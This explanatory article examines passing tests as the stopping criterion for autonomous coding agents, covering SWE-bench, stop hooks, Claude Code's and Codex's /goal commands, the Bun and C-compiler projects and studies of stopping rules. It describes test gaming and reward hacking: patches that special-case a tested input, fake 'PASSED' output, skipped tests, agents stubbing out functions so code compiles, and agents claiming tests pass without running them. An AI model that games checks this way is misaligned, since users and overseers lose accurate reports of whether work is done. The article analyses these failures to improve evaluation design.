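# Passing tests as the stopping criterion for autonomous coding agents

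## What does it mean for a coding agent to be finished when the tests pass?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a program's files, runs commands, looks at the output and decides its own next step. People use these agents to fix bugs and add features. Each task needs a stopping criterion, a condition under which it counts as finished, and the usual one is that a fixed set of automated checks must pass.

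A repository holds a program's files and a record of past changes, and the code in it is called the codebase. A patch is a set of edits to that code, listing which lines to remove and which to add. A patch submitted for review is called a pull request. A maintainer, someone responsible for what enters the project, then decides whether to merge it into the official code.

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a function that adds two numbers might supply 2 and 3 and pass only if the function returns 5. It doesn't directly show whether the function works for any other pair of numbers. A project's tests form its test suite, which a programmer can usually run with a single command. Programmers relied on test suites long before language models, largely to catch regressions, meaning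 behaviour that worked until a change broke it.

### The acceptance rule

For any given change, two groups of tests matter. A fail-to-pass test fails on the code as it stands and passes after the correct change, so it represents the thing requested. A pass-to-pass test passes already and must still pass afterwards, so it protects what worked. Call the two groups F and P. For a patch π and a test t, let t(π) be 1 if the test passes once the patch is in place, and 0 if it does not. The rule is then:

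A(π) = 1 if t(π) = 1 for every test t in F and in P; otherwise A(π) = 0.

A patch is acceptable if and only if A(π) = 1. A patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores 0, the same as a patch that passes none.

All-or-nothing scoring discards information about partial progress. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for research tasks, scored agents both on this basis and by individual checks. Runs that scored 0 under the all-or-nothing rule still passed between 52% and 66% of their checks on average. The practical argument for the stricter rule is that a patch that repairs a report but breaks the login page isn't mostly finished, and an agent shouldn't stop there.

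### Where the two groups of tests come from

To apply the rule, somebody has to know in advance which failing tests a correct change would make pass. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing systems, identifies these tests from the history of real projects. Much of the later work on coding agents uses SWE-bench or copies its design.

SWE-bench started from about 93,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and that also changed test files, which left 11,407 candidates. It split each candidate into the new or edited tests and the human fix, known as the gold patch. It then returned the repository to its state before the pull request, added the tests and ran them, applied the gold patch and ran them again. Tests that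 went from failing to passing became the fail-to-pass group, and tests that passed both times became the pass-to-pass group. Removing candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or had installation errors left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the issue text and the old codebase. The grading program applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy, adds the same tests and compares the results with the two lists. In the original procedure, a test missing from the output counts as a failure. SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the documentation of the grading program, includes a function that computes the share of tests in each list that pass and labels the task fully resolved only if both shares equal 1. Patches that pass some fail-to-pass tests and every pass-to-pass test get a "partial" label, but the benchmark's headline score is the percentage of tasks fully resolved.

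Two features of this construction limit what a pass means. Jimenez and colleagues ran only the test files that the human pull request had edited, not the project's whole suite. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, while the codebases average 438,000 lines, so a patch can break a distant part of the code and still pass. The tests also come from people who had one particular fix in mind. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests call a function that first appears in the human fix, because no agent could guess its name, but the remaining tests can still depend on the original solution in subtler ways.

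### Three patches to one function

Suppose a calendar program contains this function, which is meant to return "true" for leap years:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The second line divides the year by 4 and returns "true" if there is no remainder. A user reports that the program wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The fail-to-pass test checks that 1900 gives "false". Two pass-to-pass tests check that 2024 gives "true" and that 2023 gives "false". Three patches come in.

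| Patch | 1900 (fail-to-pass) | 2024 (pass-to-pass) | 2023 (pass-to-pass) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: implements the full calendar rule | pass | pass | pass | accept |
| B: returns "true" only if 400 divides the year | pass | fail | pass | reject |
| C: returns "false" for 1900 and keeps the old code for every other year | pass | pass | pass | accept |

Patch B fixes the reported bug but causes a regression, because the code no longer treats 2024 as a leap year. Jimenez and colleagues call this outcome "Breaking Resolved", and it was common enough in their 2023 experiments to justify the pass-to-pass tests. Of the 136 Claude 2 patches that passed every fail-to-pass test, 26 failed at least one pass-to-pass test.

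Patch C is wrong for 1800, 2100 and every other century year not divisible by 400, except 1900. The rule still accepts it because patches A and C give the same results for the three years tested. A test for 2100 would catch Patch C but would miss a patch that special-cases both 1900 and 2100.

### Why use a mechanical signal at all

Tests are easy to run once somebody has written them. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* describes a single command that takes a file of patches, applies them to the repositories, runs the tests and counts the tasks resolved. The command runs the tests in containers, which are packaged software environments that keep results consistent across computers. An agent can run a suite many times overnight without anyone there to answer questions, and a simple loop can send it back to work until the suite passes.

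Human judgement takes far more work than running tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people labelling each task separately, to produce a subset of 500. They reviewed only the tasks, not any agent's patches. Even task creation is now largely automated. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) describes a pipeline that turned pull requests from 3,971 repositories in 11 languages into 11,133 tasks with tests attached.

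Test results are less repeatable than they look when the environment is faulty. A missing component can make a test fail regardless of the patch, and the *Evaluation Guide* has separate counts for failures that probably come from the infrastructure.

### One rule, three uses

The same rule does three jobs, and arguments about "passing the tests" often slide between them.

Passing tests can be the signal to end a coding agent's run. An agent can run the repository's tests itself while it works, which is called a self-test. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies several stopping rules based on self-tests. The simplest is to submit the patch at the first self-test that reports passing tests and no failures. The agent, or the software around it, has to decide whether to stop based on what it can observe at that moment.

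Passing tests can also be the criterion for grading agents on a benchmark. Researchers use this grade to compare systems after the runs are over. Grading normally relies on hidden tests, which the agent never sees, rather than visible tests, whose code or results it can see while it works. SWE-bench hides its grading tests, though an agent can still run whatever tests the old repository contains. The grade can differ greatly from the test result the agent stopped on. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features over successive stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test also passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests.

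Finally, the acceptance rule can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. Under the acceptance rule, an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the model learns from the contrast between successes and failures on the same task. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that this signal is strongest when about half the attempts pass. One of its measures counts the pairs that match a success with a failure. Eight attempts split evenly give 16 such pairs, while one success and seven failures give 7. Eight failures give none, so the computation used on them produces no contrast to learn from.

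An obvious remedy is to reward the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared this with all-or-nothing reward and found that partial credit sped up early learning but did not raise the final level of performance. The all-or-nothing rule is therefore less wasteful in training than it first appears, at least for the code-generation models in that comparison.

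The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. At the end of a run, a user gets one bad patch. In a benchmark, the score becomes less accurate. In training, the error changes the model, because a model that receives a reward of 1 for patch C becomes more likely to write patches like C.

### False passes, false rejections and gaming

A false pass is a wrong or incomplete patch that passes the tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values. One agent's patch passed but failed with an error when only x had missing values.

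In a false rejection, the reverse case, a correct patch fails the tests. OpenAI's 2024 page describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings. A sensible repair fails the test unless it issues a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the often-failed tasks OpenAI audited had tests that reject correct solutions.

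Some false passes are honest mistakes. Suppose a programmer trying to fix the leap-year function gets the calendar rule wrong and writes a patch in which no century year counts as a leap year. All three tests pass, but the function now gets the year 2000 wrong, which the old code handled correctly. Patch C, by contrast, is built around the test's input. This is test gaming, which means passing the tests in a way that departs from the task. It is a form of reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measured objective without achieving what the measure stands for.

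Besides special-casing an input, a patch can interfere with the test report, for instance by printing its own "PASSED" lines. The SWE-bench grading program guards against this by comparing the printed log with the exit status, a number the test command returns when it finishes. It also counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure, because otherwise a patch could get full marks by causing them all to be skipped.

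Passing the tests, doing the task and improving the codebase are therefore three different things. Patch C passes the tests but doesn't do the task, while a scikit-learn repair does the task but fails because its warning text is wrong. It is harder to notice when a patch does the task without improving the codebase, because both the tests and the user may be satisfied. Jimenez and colleagues describe a Claude 2 patch for a scikit-learn function that crashed on true-or-false values. The patch works and passes every test, but it adds a helper function to convert the values, duplicating what the existing input check could already do. The human fix simply used that check's built-in option. A maintainer may well refuse a patch like Claude 2's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this possibility in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by asking maintainers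 to review patches that had already passed the benchmark's grader.

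## How do agents and their users build tests into the decision to stop?

A coding agent works in turns. Each turn ends when the agent writes a reply, and control then normally returns to the user. The main designs differ in what happens at that point. Most of the examples here come from two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Design | Who runs the tests | Who reads the result | What the judge can see | What ends the run if the tests never pass |
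|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | The agent | The same agent | The repository and the output of its own commands | The agent's judgement that it is done or needs help |
| A script repeats the prompt (Ralph loop) | The agent | The agent; the script only looks for a completion phrase | The agent's written output | A limit on repetitions, or the user |
| A script runs the tests at the exit (stop hook) | The script | The script | The test command's exit status | A guard in the script, a cap on repeated blocks, or the user |
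| A second model judges a condition (`/goal` in Claude Code) | The agent | A smaller model | Only the conversation | A turn limit, a verdict of "impossible", or the user |
| The agent checks its own goal (`/goal` in Codex) | The agent | The same agent | The repository, logs and test output | A budget, an obstacle the agent can't remove, or the user |

### The agent decides for itself

By default, an agent stops when it judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a "like" button. Claude Code reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result. The user then checks it before writing the next prompt.

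A passing self-test influences the agent's decision to stop but doesn't determine it. The agent can stop while a test is failing or without running any, and it can keep working after everything passes, which costs money. Users can write instructions for how the agent should check its work. The guide's sample instructions for web pages tell the agent to open the page, click the new button, look for errors in the browser and restart the checks if any step fails. But the model may not follow such instructions.

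### Repeating the prompt until a phrase appears

In 2025 the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley described a cruder method, called the Ralph Wiggum loop or Ralph loop, that runs the agent repeatedly with the same prompt. The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports that it went viral that December. Huntley's website describes it as a brute-force technique that feeds errors back into simple prompts. The edited files stay in place between runs, so each run continues from the last.

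Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, an add-on for Claude Code, takes a prompt, to which the user can add a completion phrase and a limit on repetitions:

```text
/ralph-loop "Fix the leap-year bug and make every test pass"
    --max-iterations 10 --completion-promise "DONE"
```

When the agent tries to finish, one add-on looks for the word "DONE" in the agent's output. If the word isn't there, the add-on sends the same prompt again, up to ten times. It doesn't run the tests, so an agent can end the run by printing "DONE" even if half the tests are failing.

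Running an agent in a loop doesn't help much when the request is wrong. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes an experiment whose author hadn't really read the specifications he gave the loop. The specifications were "way off base", and the output was bad too. One lesson he drew was that you need to know what end state you want and how you will test for it.

### Running the tests at the exit

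A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically when a particular event occurs. A stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes a reply, and it can run the test suite. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the agent may stop if the hook returns an exit status of 0. If the status is 2, the agent receives the hook's error message and goes back to work.

When a hook script runs the tests, the decision to stop no longer depends on the agent's own account of them. To keep the agent working after a failure, the script has to return 2 or an explicit instruction to block. By default, Claude Code treats any exit code other than 0 or 2 as a fault in the hook and lets the agent stop. Test commands commonly return 1 when a test fails, so a hook that contained only the test command would let the agent finish with failing tests.

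A run may also never end, for instance because a missing component makes a test fail whatever the agent does. Claude Code overrides a stop hook that has blocked the agent from stopping eight times in a row, but only if the agent has made no tool call (such as an edit or a command) in between, so an agent that keeps trying new edits never reaches that cap. Anthropic therefore advises script writers to check the `stop_hook_active` field, which shows whether the hook has already sent the agent back, and to let the agent stop if it has.

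That guard weakens the test requirement considerably. claudefa.st, a third-party site about Claude Code, publishes a script that uses it. The script blocks only the agent's first attempt to stop. On the second, it exits before running the tests, so the agent can finish with the same failures, although the site claims that the agent "literally cannot stop responding until tests pass". The script also gives the test suite 60 seconds to run. If the suite takes longer, the script crashes and returns 1, which also lets the agent stop. A counter that let the agent stop after, say, five failed attempts would be a better compromise.

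Even a strict hook runs whatever tests are in the repository at that moment, including any the agent has edited.

Claude Code also has hooks that call a model. A prompt hook has a model make a decision from the information the hook supplies. An agent hook starts a second agent that can read files and run commands, with up to 50 turns of tool use and a default time limit of 60 seconds. Anthropic still labels agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production work.

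### Asking a second model

Claude Code's `/goal` command is a ready-made prompt hook that lasts for one session. The user types a condition, and the agent starts working towards it. According to Anthropic's official documentation, *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small, fast model checks the condition after each turn. It receives the condition and the conversation so far, and returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent takes another turn with the reason as guidance. Both "met" and "impossible" end the goal, but "impossible" also records a failure.

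The judge doesn't run commands or read files. Anthropic explains that a condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass" works because the working agent runs the tests and their output appears in the conversation.

If the agent writes "all tests pass" without having run them, the judge may notice that there is no test output and send the agent back to work. But the judge can't run the tests itself, and if it accepts the claim, the goal ends as achieved. Other errors are harder to spot, such as when the agent runs the suite and then edits the code again, or runs only one test file out of twenty. The conversation may contain evidence of these errors, but a small model has to notice it. The separate judge therefore protects better against an agent that stops too early than against one that misreports its results. A user who needs both protections can add a stop hook that runs the tests.

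A good condition asks for evidence the judge can read. For the leap-year bug, it might be:

```text
/goal Every test in tests/dates passes.
Prove it by running "pytest tests/dates" after your last edit and
showing the full output and an exit status of 0.
Change no file except src/dates.py, and run "git status --short"
to confirm this.
Stop after 15 turns and list any tests that still fail.
```

The first sentence gives the end state. The second names the command that proves it (pytest is a common testing tool for Python) and rules out results from before the last edit. The third protects the tests from changes, and its command lists the files with uncommitted changes. The last sentence limits the length of the run. Claude Code has no separate counter for that limit, so the agent reports its progress in the conversation, where the judge reads it.

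Patch C, which special-cases the year 1900, would satisfy this condition completely. It passes every test and changes only the permitted file.

### How Codex does it

OpenAI added its own `/goal` command to Codex on 30 April 2026, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI /goal Workflows*. It looks similar to the user, but here the model that does the work also marks the goal complete, according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*. After each turn, Codex can start another with a prompt that reminds the model of the objective and tells it to check concrete evidence, such as changed files and test results, before declaring success. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* states the rule more loosely, saying that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition.

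OpenAI recommends telling the agent what counts as success and what to do if it gets stuck. Its main example asks Codex to get a shop's checkout delay below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests keep passing. Codex hasn't met the goal if it only cuts the delay from 180 to 135, or if it makes checkout faster but fails the tests. If the speed measurement can't run, Codex should report the obstacle. A goal can also have a budget. When it runs out, Codex should stop substantive work and summarise its progress, but OpenAI explicitly says this doesn't count as completing the goal.

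Codex judges its own work, though it can rerun the tests and open the files. Claude Code uses a judge that didn't write the code, but that judge depends on what the coding agent shows it. Neither company's guide gives an error rate for these verdicts, so it is hard to say which weakness matters more in practice.

### The same result as a training reward

When the acceptance rule supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, it also shapes the decision to stop. One common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that task. If two out of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. Those steps include running a self-test and deciding to stop, so the model learns when to stop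 from the same result that a stop hook would use.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its developers had written most of it in the programming language Zig and kept finding memory errors, many of which Rust, another language, rejects before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an employee's account of his employer's model.

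The project already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million individual checks.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to map Zig patterns to Rust, tried the process on three files and then ran it on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 instances of Claude worked at once. Two other instances reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to find faults. The agents first fixed about 16,000 compiler errors (faults that prevent the code from being built into a runnable program), then worked through the failing tests. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, the full suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped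 or deleted a test. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

While waiting for the suite to pass, Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, read a lot of the code next to the original, and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging the code, he checked that the tests were really running and tried the program by hand, but he still didn't consider it ready for release.

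He was right to wait, because the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a check in the Zig code that also performed a necessary step. Rust removes that kind of check from the version users receive, so the step was missing there, although the developers' version still worked. Another came from a placeholder number an agent had left in the code. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

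The suite also produced at least one false rejection. A test required Bun to report an error on a file with 25,000 nested levels, because the old version couldn't read such a file. The Rust version, which used less memory, read the file and so failed the test.

After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began continuously testing Bun's file readers with generated inputs. About 4% of the Rust code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the language's memory guarantees don't fully apply. But the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, and Anthropic has used the port in Claude Code since June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the then-unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code.

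### A C compiler from 16 parallel agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler for the language C. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which he published in February 2026, reports that the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

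Carlini used a Ralph loop with no exit condition, so when one session ended, another began. Each agent used the tests to choose its next problem, but a person had to decide when the project was over.

Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the environment the agents worked in. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build real programs and designed new tests when he saw the agents making mistakes. He also kept the printed output short and added a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours testing. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

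The Linux kernel was a harder problem. Building it was one large test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle, a trusted source of correct results. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was probably in the randomly selected files, and further rounds could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

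The agents' compiler is not a replacement for GCC. It still calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. The code it generates with all optimisations on is slower than GCC's with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and fixes often broke what already worked. He warns that "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

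### Why ports suit this criterion

For most programming tasks, somebody has to decide what the software should do and then write tests for it. In a port, the old program's behaviour specifies nearly all of what the new one should do, and its test suite exists before the agent starts. Almost every test works as a fail-to-pass test, because the new program can't do anything yet. Bun's tens of thousands of tests are a much stronger requirement than the single fail-to-pass test in the median SWE-bench task.

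The original program can also act as an oracle where the suite has gaps. Bun's reviewers could compare each new file with the Zig file it came from. Carlini's agents wrote a compiler from scratch rather than porting one, but they had much the same advantage because C has a public standard and they could compare their compiler with GCC. Willison (2026) calls tests designed to run against different implementations of the same standard "conformance suites". In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) also relays the view of Chris Lattner, an experienced compiler designer who reviewed Carlini's project, that rewriting and translating code are becoming natural work for AI.

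Both projects had unusually good tests and an expert in charge, so they are weak evidence about ordinary software work. A port can also reproduce the original's mistakes. Bun's agents copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and the smaller file-name limit then made the error possible to trigger. A new feature has no old program to copy or compare with, so its tests can only be as good as somebody's description of what the feature should do.

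## Can an agent tell from its own test runs when to stop?

An agent fixing an ordinary bug can't see the tests that will grade its patch. It can run the repository's tests and any it writes itself, and it must use the results to decide whether to stop, keep working or give up. *EET* (2026), which proposes a way to end runs early, points out that the model makes this decision by default, unless a fixed budget runs out first.

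### Grading every patch along the way

A benchmark score covers only the final patch, so it can't show when the agent should have stopped. Yang and colleagues recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open-weight models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They reconstructed the patch as it stood after each command, calculated the run's cost up to that point, and graded the patch with hidden tests whose results the agent never saw.

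These recordings let researchers test a stopping rule without running the model again. A rule that only ends the run changes nothing before that point, so the recording already contains the patch the rule would submit. Comparing that patch with the final patch from the same run also removes most of the random variation between runs. On one set of 178 tasks, Yang and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point change in the percentage of tasks resolved would take 56 tasks with this method and 1,184 with separate runs, which is more than twice the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

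In this study, a self-test is a command that runs the repository's own test program after the agent has changed something. Scripts that the agent writes and runs directly don't count.

### What agents do after the first pass

The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Mini-SWE-agent offers little more than a command line. SWE-agent adds a file viewer, an editor and a review step before submission.

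| | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one passing self-test | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those runs' cost that came after the first pass | 42% | 66% |
| Share of those runs that submitted the patch they already had | 80–87% | 55–58% |
| Share of those runs that passed on a wrong patch and later repaired it | 2–6% | 7–9% |

In mini-SWE-agent, the model ran 18 more commands after its first passing self-test, most of them to run further tests, write new test scripts or clean up files.

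The extra work after a passing self-test is not always wasted, because the patch may still be wrong. Of the mini-SWE-agent runs with a passing self-test, 25–34% had a patch at that point that the hidden tests rejected. But only 2–6% of these runs went on to turn a wrong patch into a right one, so continuing rarely helped. An unnoticed false pass can also cause trouble later, when new requests build on the same code.

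Running the most relevant tests helps only modestly. In 52% of the 893 runs that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent ran the file or module that holds the hidden tests, and 72% of those patches were correct, compared with 60% when it ran other tests from the repository. Running that file is a weak check because the agent has the old version, without the tests that the human developers added with their fix.

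Scripts that the agent writes for itself are even weaker evidence. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that agents' test files contained more print statements than assertions, which check a value and fail if it is wrong. A script that only prints a value finishes normally whatever the value is, so the agent has to read the output and judge it. When the researchers changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files, the number of tasks resolved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B scored 8.7 points lower when any script that ran without an error was treated as a pass and the agent stopped there.

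Agents also keep working long after their first correct patch, not just after their first passing self-test. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured this for five models, including two closed ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on tasks in Python and other languages. In successful runs, the median share of steps after the first correct patch was 54% for Haiku, 36% for Luna, and between 35% and 60% for the two open models in the main experiments. In about half to two-thirds of those steps, the agent was checking its work. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

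A perfect stopping rule could save these shares, but an agent can't apply one because it can't tell the first correct patch from a false pass using its own test output.

### Stopping after one pass or two

Yang and colleagues tested two stopping rules that use only what the agent can see. Under "first pass", the agent submits its patch as soon as a self-test passes. Under "twice passed", it submits once two self-tests in a row have passed on the same patch. Suppose an agent fixes the leap-year function, passes its tests, edits the function again, passes, and then passes once more without another edit. It would submit the first version under first pass, and the second version under twice passed, after the third test run.

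Running the same tests again provides little new information about the code. The second pass is probably useful because it shows that the agent has stopped editing, at least for the moment.

For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the "first pass" rule saved 24–31% of the cost but lost up to 3.9 points on tasks not used to design the rules. The "twice passed" rule saved 18–23% on such tasks and lost 1.3 to 1.7 points. In 386 new runs of the same tasks, made to check whether the result would hold, "twice passed" saved 23% and lost 1.0 point.

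They defined success in advance. For quality, they used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin, here 2 points. The estimated loss was 1.0 point, but its 95% confidence interval extended beyond the margin. The saving is therefore well supported, but the claim that stopping early does no meaningful harm is not.

An earlier analysis of the same runs had passed the test, with an estimated loss of zero. But when it compared the agent's files with the last saved version, it left out "staged" edits, which the agent had already marked for the next save. Some finished patches looked empty and were scored as failures, so working to the end seemed less useful than it was. Correcting the error moved the estimate by one point, and Yang and colleagues withdrew the stronger claim.

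Whether a 23% saving is worth a one-point drop in the solve rate depends on the value of a solved task. Over 100 runs, the rule saves the cost of 23 runs and leaves one more task unsolved. If a run costs 50 cents, the rule saves $11.50 for each additional failure, and paying a developer to find and fix the bug by hand will usually cost more. The rule makes more sense for cheap, low-stakes work, or where someone will check every patch anyway.

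A stopping rule with perfect hindsight gives an upper limit on savings. If it could stop only when self-tests passed and never lost a solved task, it would save 25% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent. If it could stop at any point, it would save 73–90%, depending on the model. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, about half of that saving came from stopping as soon as the patch was right, and the rest came from abandoning runs that would never succeed.

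Abandoning failing runs early is hard to do well. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that a program that predicts failure may only be detecting that the task is difficult, in which case skipping the task at the start would have been less wasteful. A rule that restarts unpromising runs should therefore have to do better than both restarting the same share of runs at random and restarting none. In Yang and colleagues' runs, a second attempt succeeded only 16% of the time when the first had failed.

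### Asking the agent whether it is done

A more obvious approach is to give the model better instructions and let it decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues told Qwen3.6-27B to submit as soon as its fix worked and the relevant tests passed. This saved 8.4%, much less than the external rules did. They also had the model choose between submitting and continuing at its first passing self-test. It chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases, though the patch was already right in 61–72% of the cases where it chose to continue.

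A second copy of the model, given only the bug report, the patch and the test output, did somewhat better. This setup resembles the judge in Claude Code's `/goal`, except that the second copy could read the patch. It saved 14.0%. On the same runs, the twice-passed rule saved 20.8%, and counting passes is simpler than prompting either copy of the model. The second copy was also too cautious, marking 160 of the 272 correct patches as needing more work.

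Training the agent to stop worked better than asking it to. The researchers cut the agent's own recorded runs at the point where the "twice passed" rule would have stopped them, and trained the model to submit there. Averaged over six training runs, the new agent saved 30% without any external rule and lost 1.2 points, though the researchers again couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The stopping points had to be tied to the test results; a model trained to stop at random earlier points resolved only 2.2% of its tasks.

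### Where the loss comes from

The "twice passed" rule lost 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent with the same model. Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a formula.

Let Q(π) be the 1 or 0 that the acceptance rule gives patch π on the hidden tests. Call the patch at the stopping point π_stop and the patch the agent would have submitted at the end π_end. For a single run, stopping early changes the result by

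Q(π_stop) − Q(π_end).

If the rule never fires, the run continues to the end and the change is 0. If the rule fires but the agent would not have edited the patch again, the two patches are identical and the change is also 0. Only runs in which the rule fires and the patch would later have changed can make a difference. Three quantities describe them:

- r is the share of all runs in which the rule fires.
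- u is the share of those runs in which the patch would later have changed.
- δ is the net repair per change. Among the runs whose patch would have changed, it is the share that would have gone from wrong to right, minus the share that would have gone from right to wrong.

Averaged over all runs, the change in the share of tasks resolved is

ΔQ = −r · u · δ.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and the rule fires in 600 of them, so r = 0.6. In 150 of the 600, the agent would have edited the patch again, so u = 0.25. Those edits would have repaired 21 wrong patches, broken 6 right ones and left the verdict on the other 123 unchanged. The net gain from continuing is 15 patches out of 150, so δ = 0.1. Then

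ΔQ = −0.6 × 0.25 × 0.1 = −0.015.

Stopping early loses 1.5 points, or 15 solved tasks in 1,000.

In SWE-agent, the twice passed rule fired in 88% of runs, the patch would have changed in 40% of those, and the net repair was 0.08. The product of the three is 0.028, the loss of 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the patch would have changed in only 10% of the stopped runs and the net repair was 0.07, so a loss of 0.3 points implies that the rule fired in a little over 40% of runs. Net repair was about the same in both scaffolds, but SWE-agent lost about nine times as much because the rule fired twice as often and the agent was four times as likely to edit again.

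SWE-agent resolved 81% of one set of tasks, against 75% for mini-SWE-agent, at 2.6 times the cost over the whole comparison. Part of its advantage came from the work it did after its first passing self-test, when its edits turned 24 wrong patches into right ones and broke 3 that had been right. Stopping after four passes on the same patch kept nearly all of this benefit and still saved about a third of the cost.

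The overall loss of 0.3 points makes the "twice passed" rule look somewhat better than it is. It covers 1,484 runs, including 712 that the researchers used to design the rules, where "twice passed" happened to gain 0.7 points. On the other 772 runs, the reported results average to a loss of about 1.3 points. SWE-agent ran the same tasks as those 772 runs, so comparing its 2.8 with 1.3 is fairer than comparing it with 0.3. The scaffold still makes a difference, but a smaller one than the overall figure implies.

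Net repair was negative for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which broke more patches than it repaired after its tests had passed. The twice-passed rule therefore raised the share of tasks it resolved by 0.9 points, while cutting its cost by 13.5%. The rule almost never stopped four other models, because the repository's tests passed during at most 6% of their runs.

Anyone running an agent can measure r and u from ordinary logs. Estimating δ requires hidden tests or careful human review, and δ varies too much between models to rely on someone else's estimate. If u is close to zero, stopping early is nearly harmless whatever δ is.

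All eight models were open, and four came from the Qwen family. The researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could. The tasks came from nine Python repositories whose tests would run in the researchers' environment. Cim and colleagues show that closed models also keep working after writing a correct patch, but did not test either rule.

### When the tests cannot pass

A rule that stops an agent when its tests pass provides no stopping point for a run in which they can't pass. The agent may lack permission to edit a file, or the tests may need a component it can't install. The bug can still be fixed, but only after somebody repairs the environment.

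*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ImpasseBench, a benchmark for seeing what agents do in this position. The researchers took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python repositories and introduced twelve kinds of fault, or blocker. They kept the tests correct, whereas some other studies make tests contradict the task to see whether agents will cheat.
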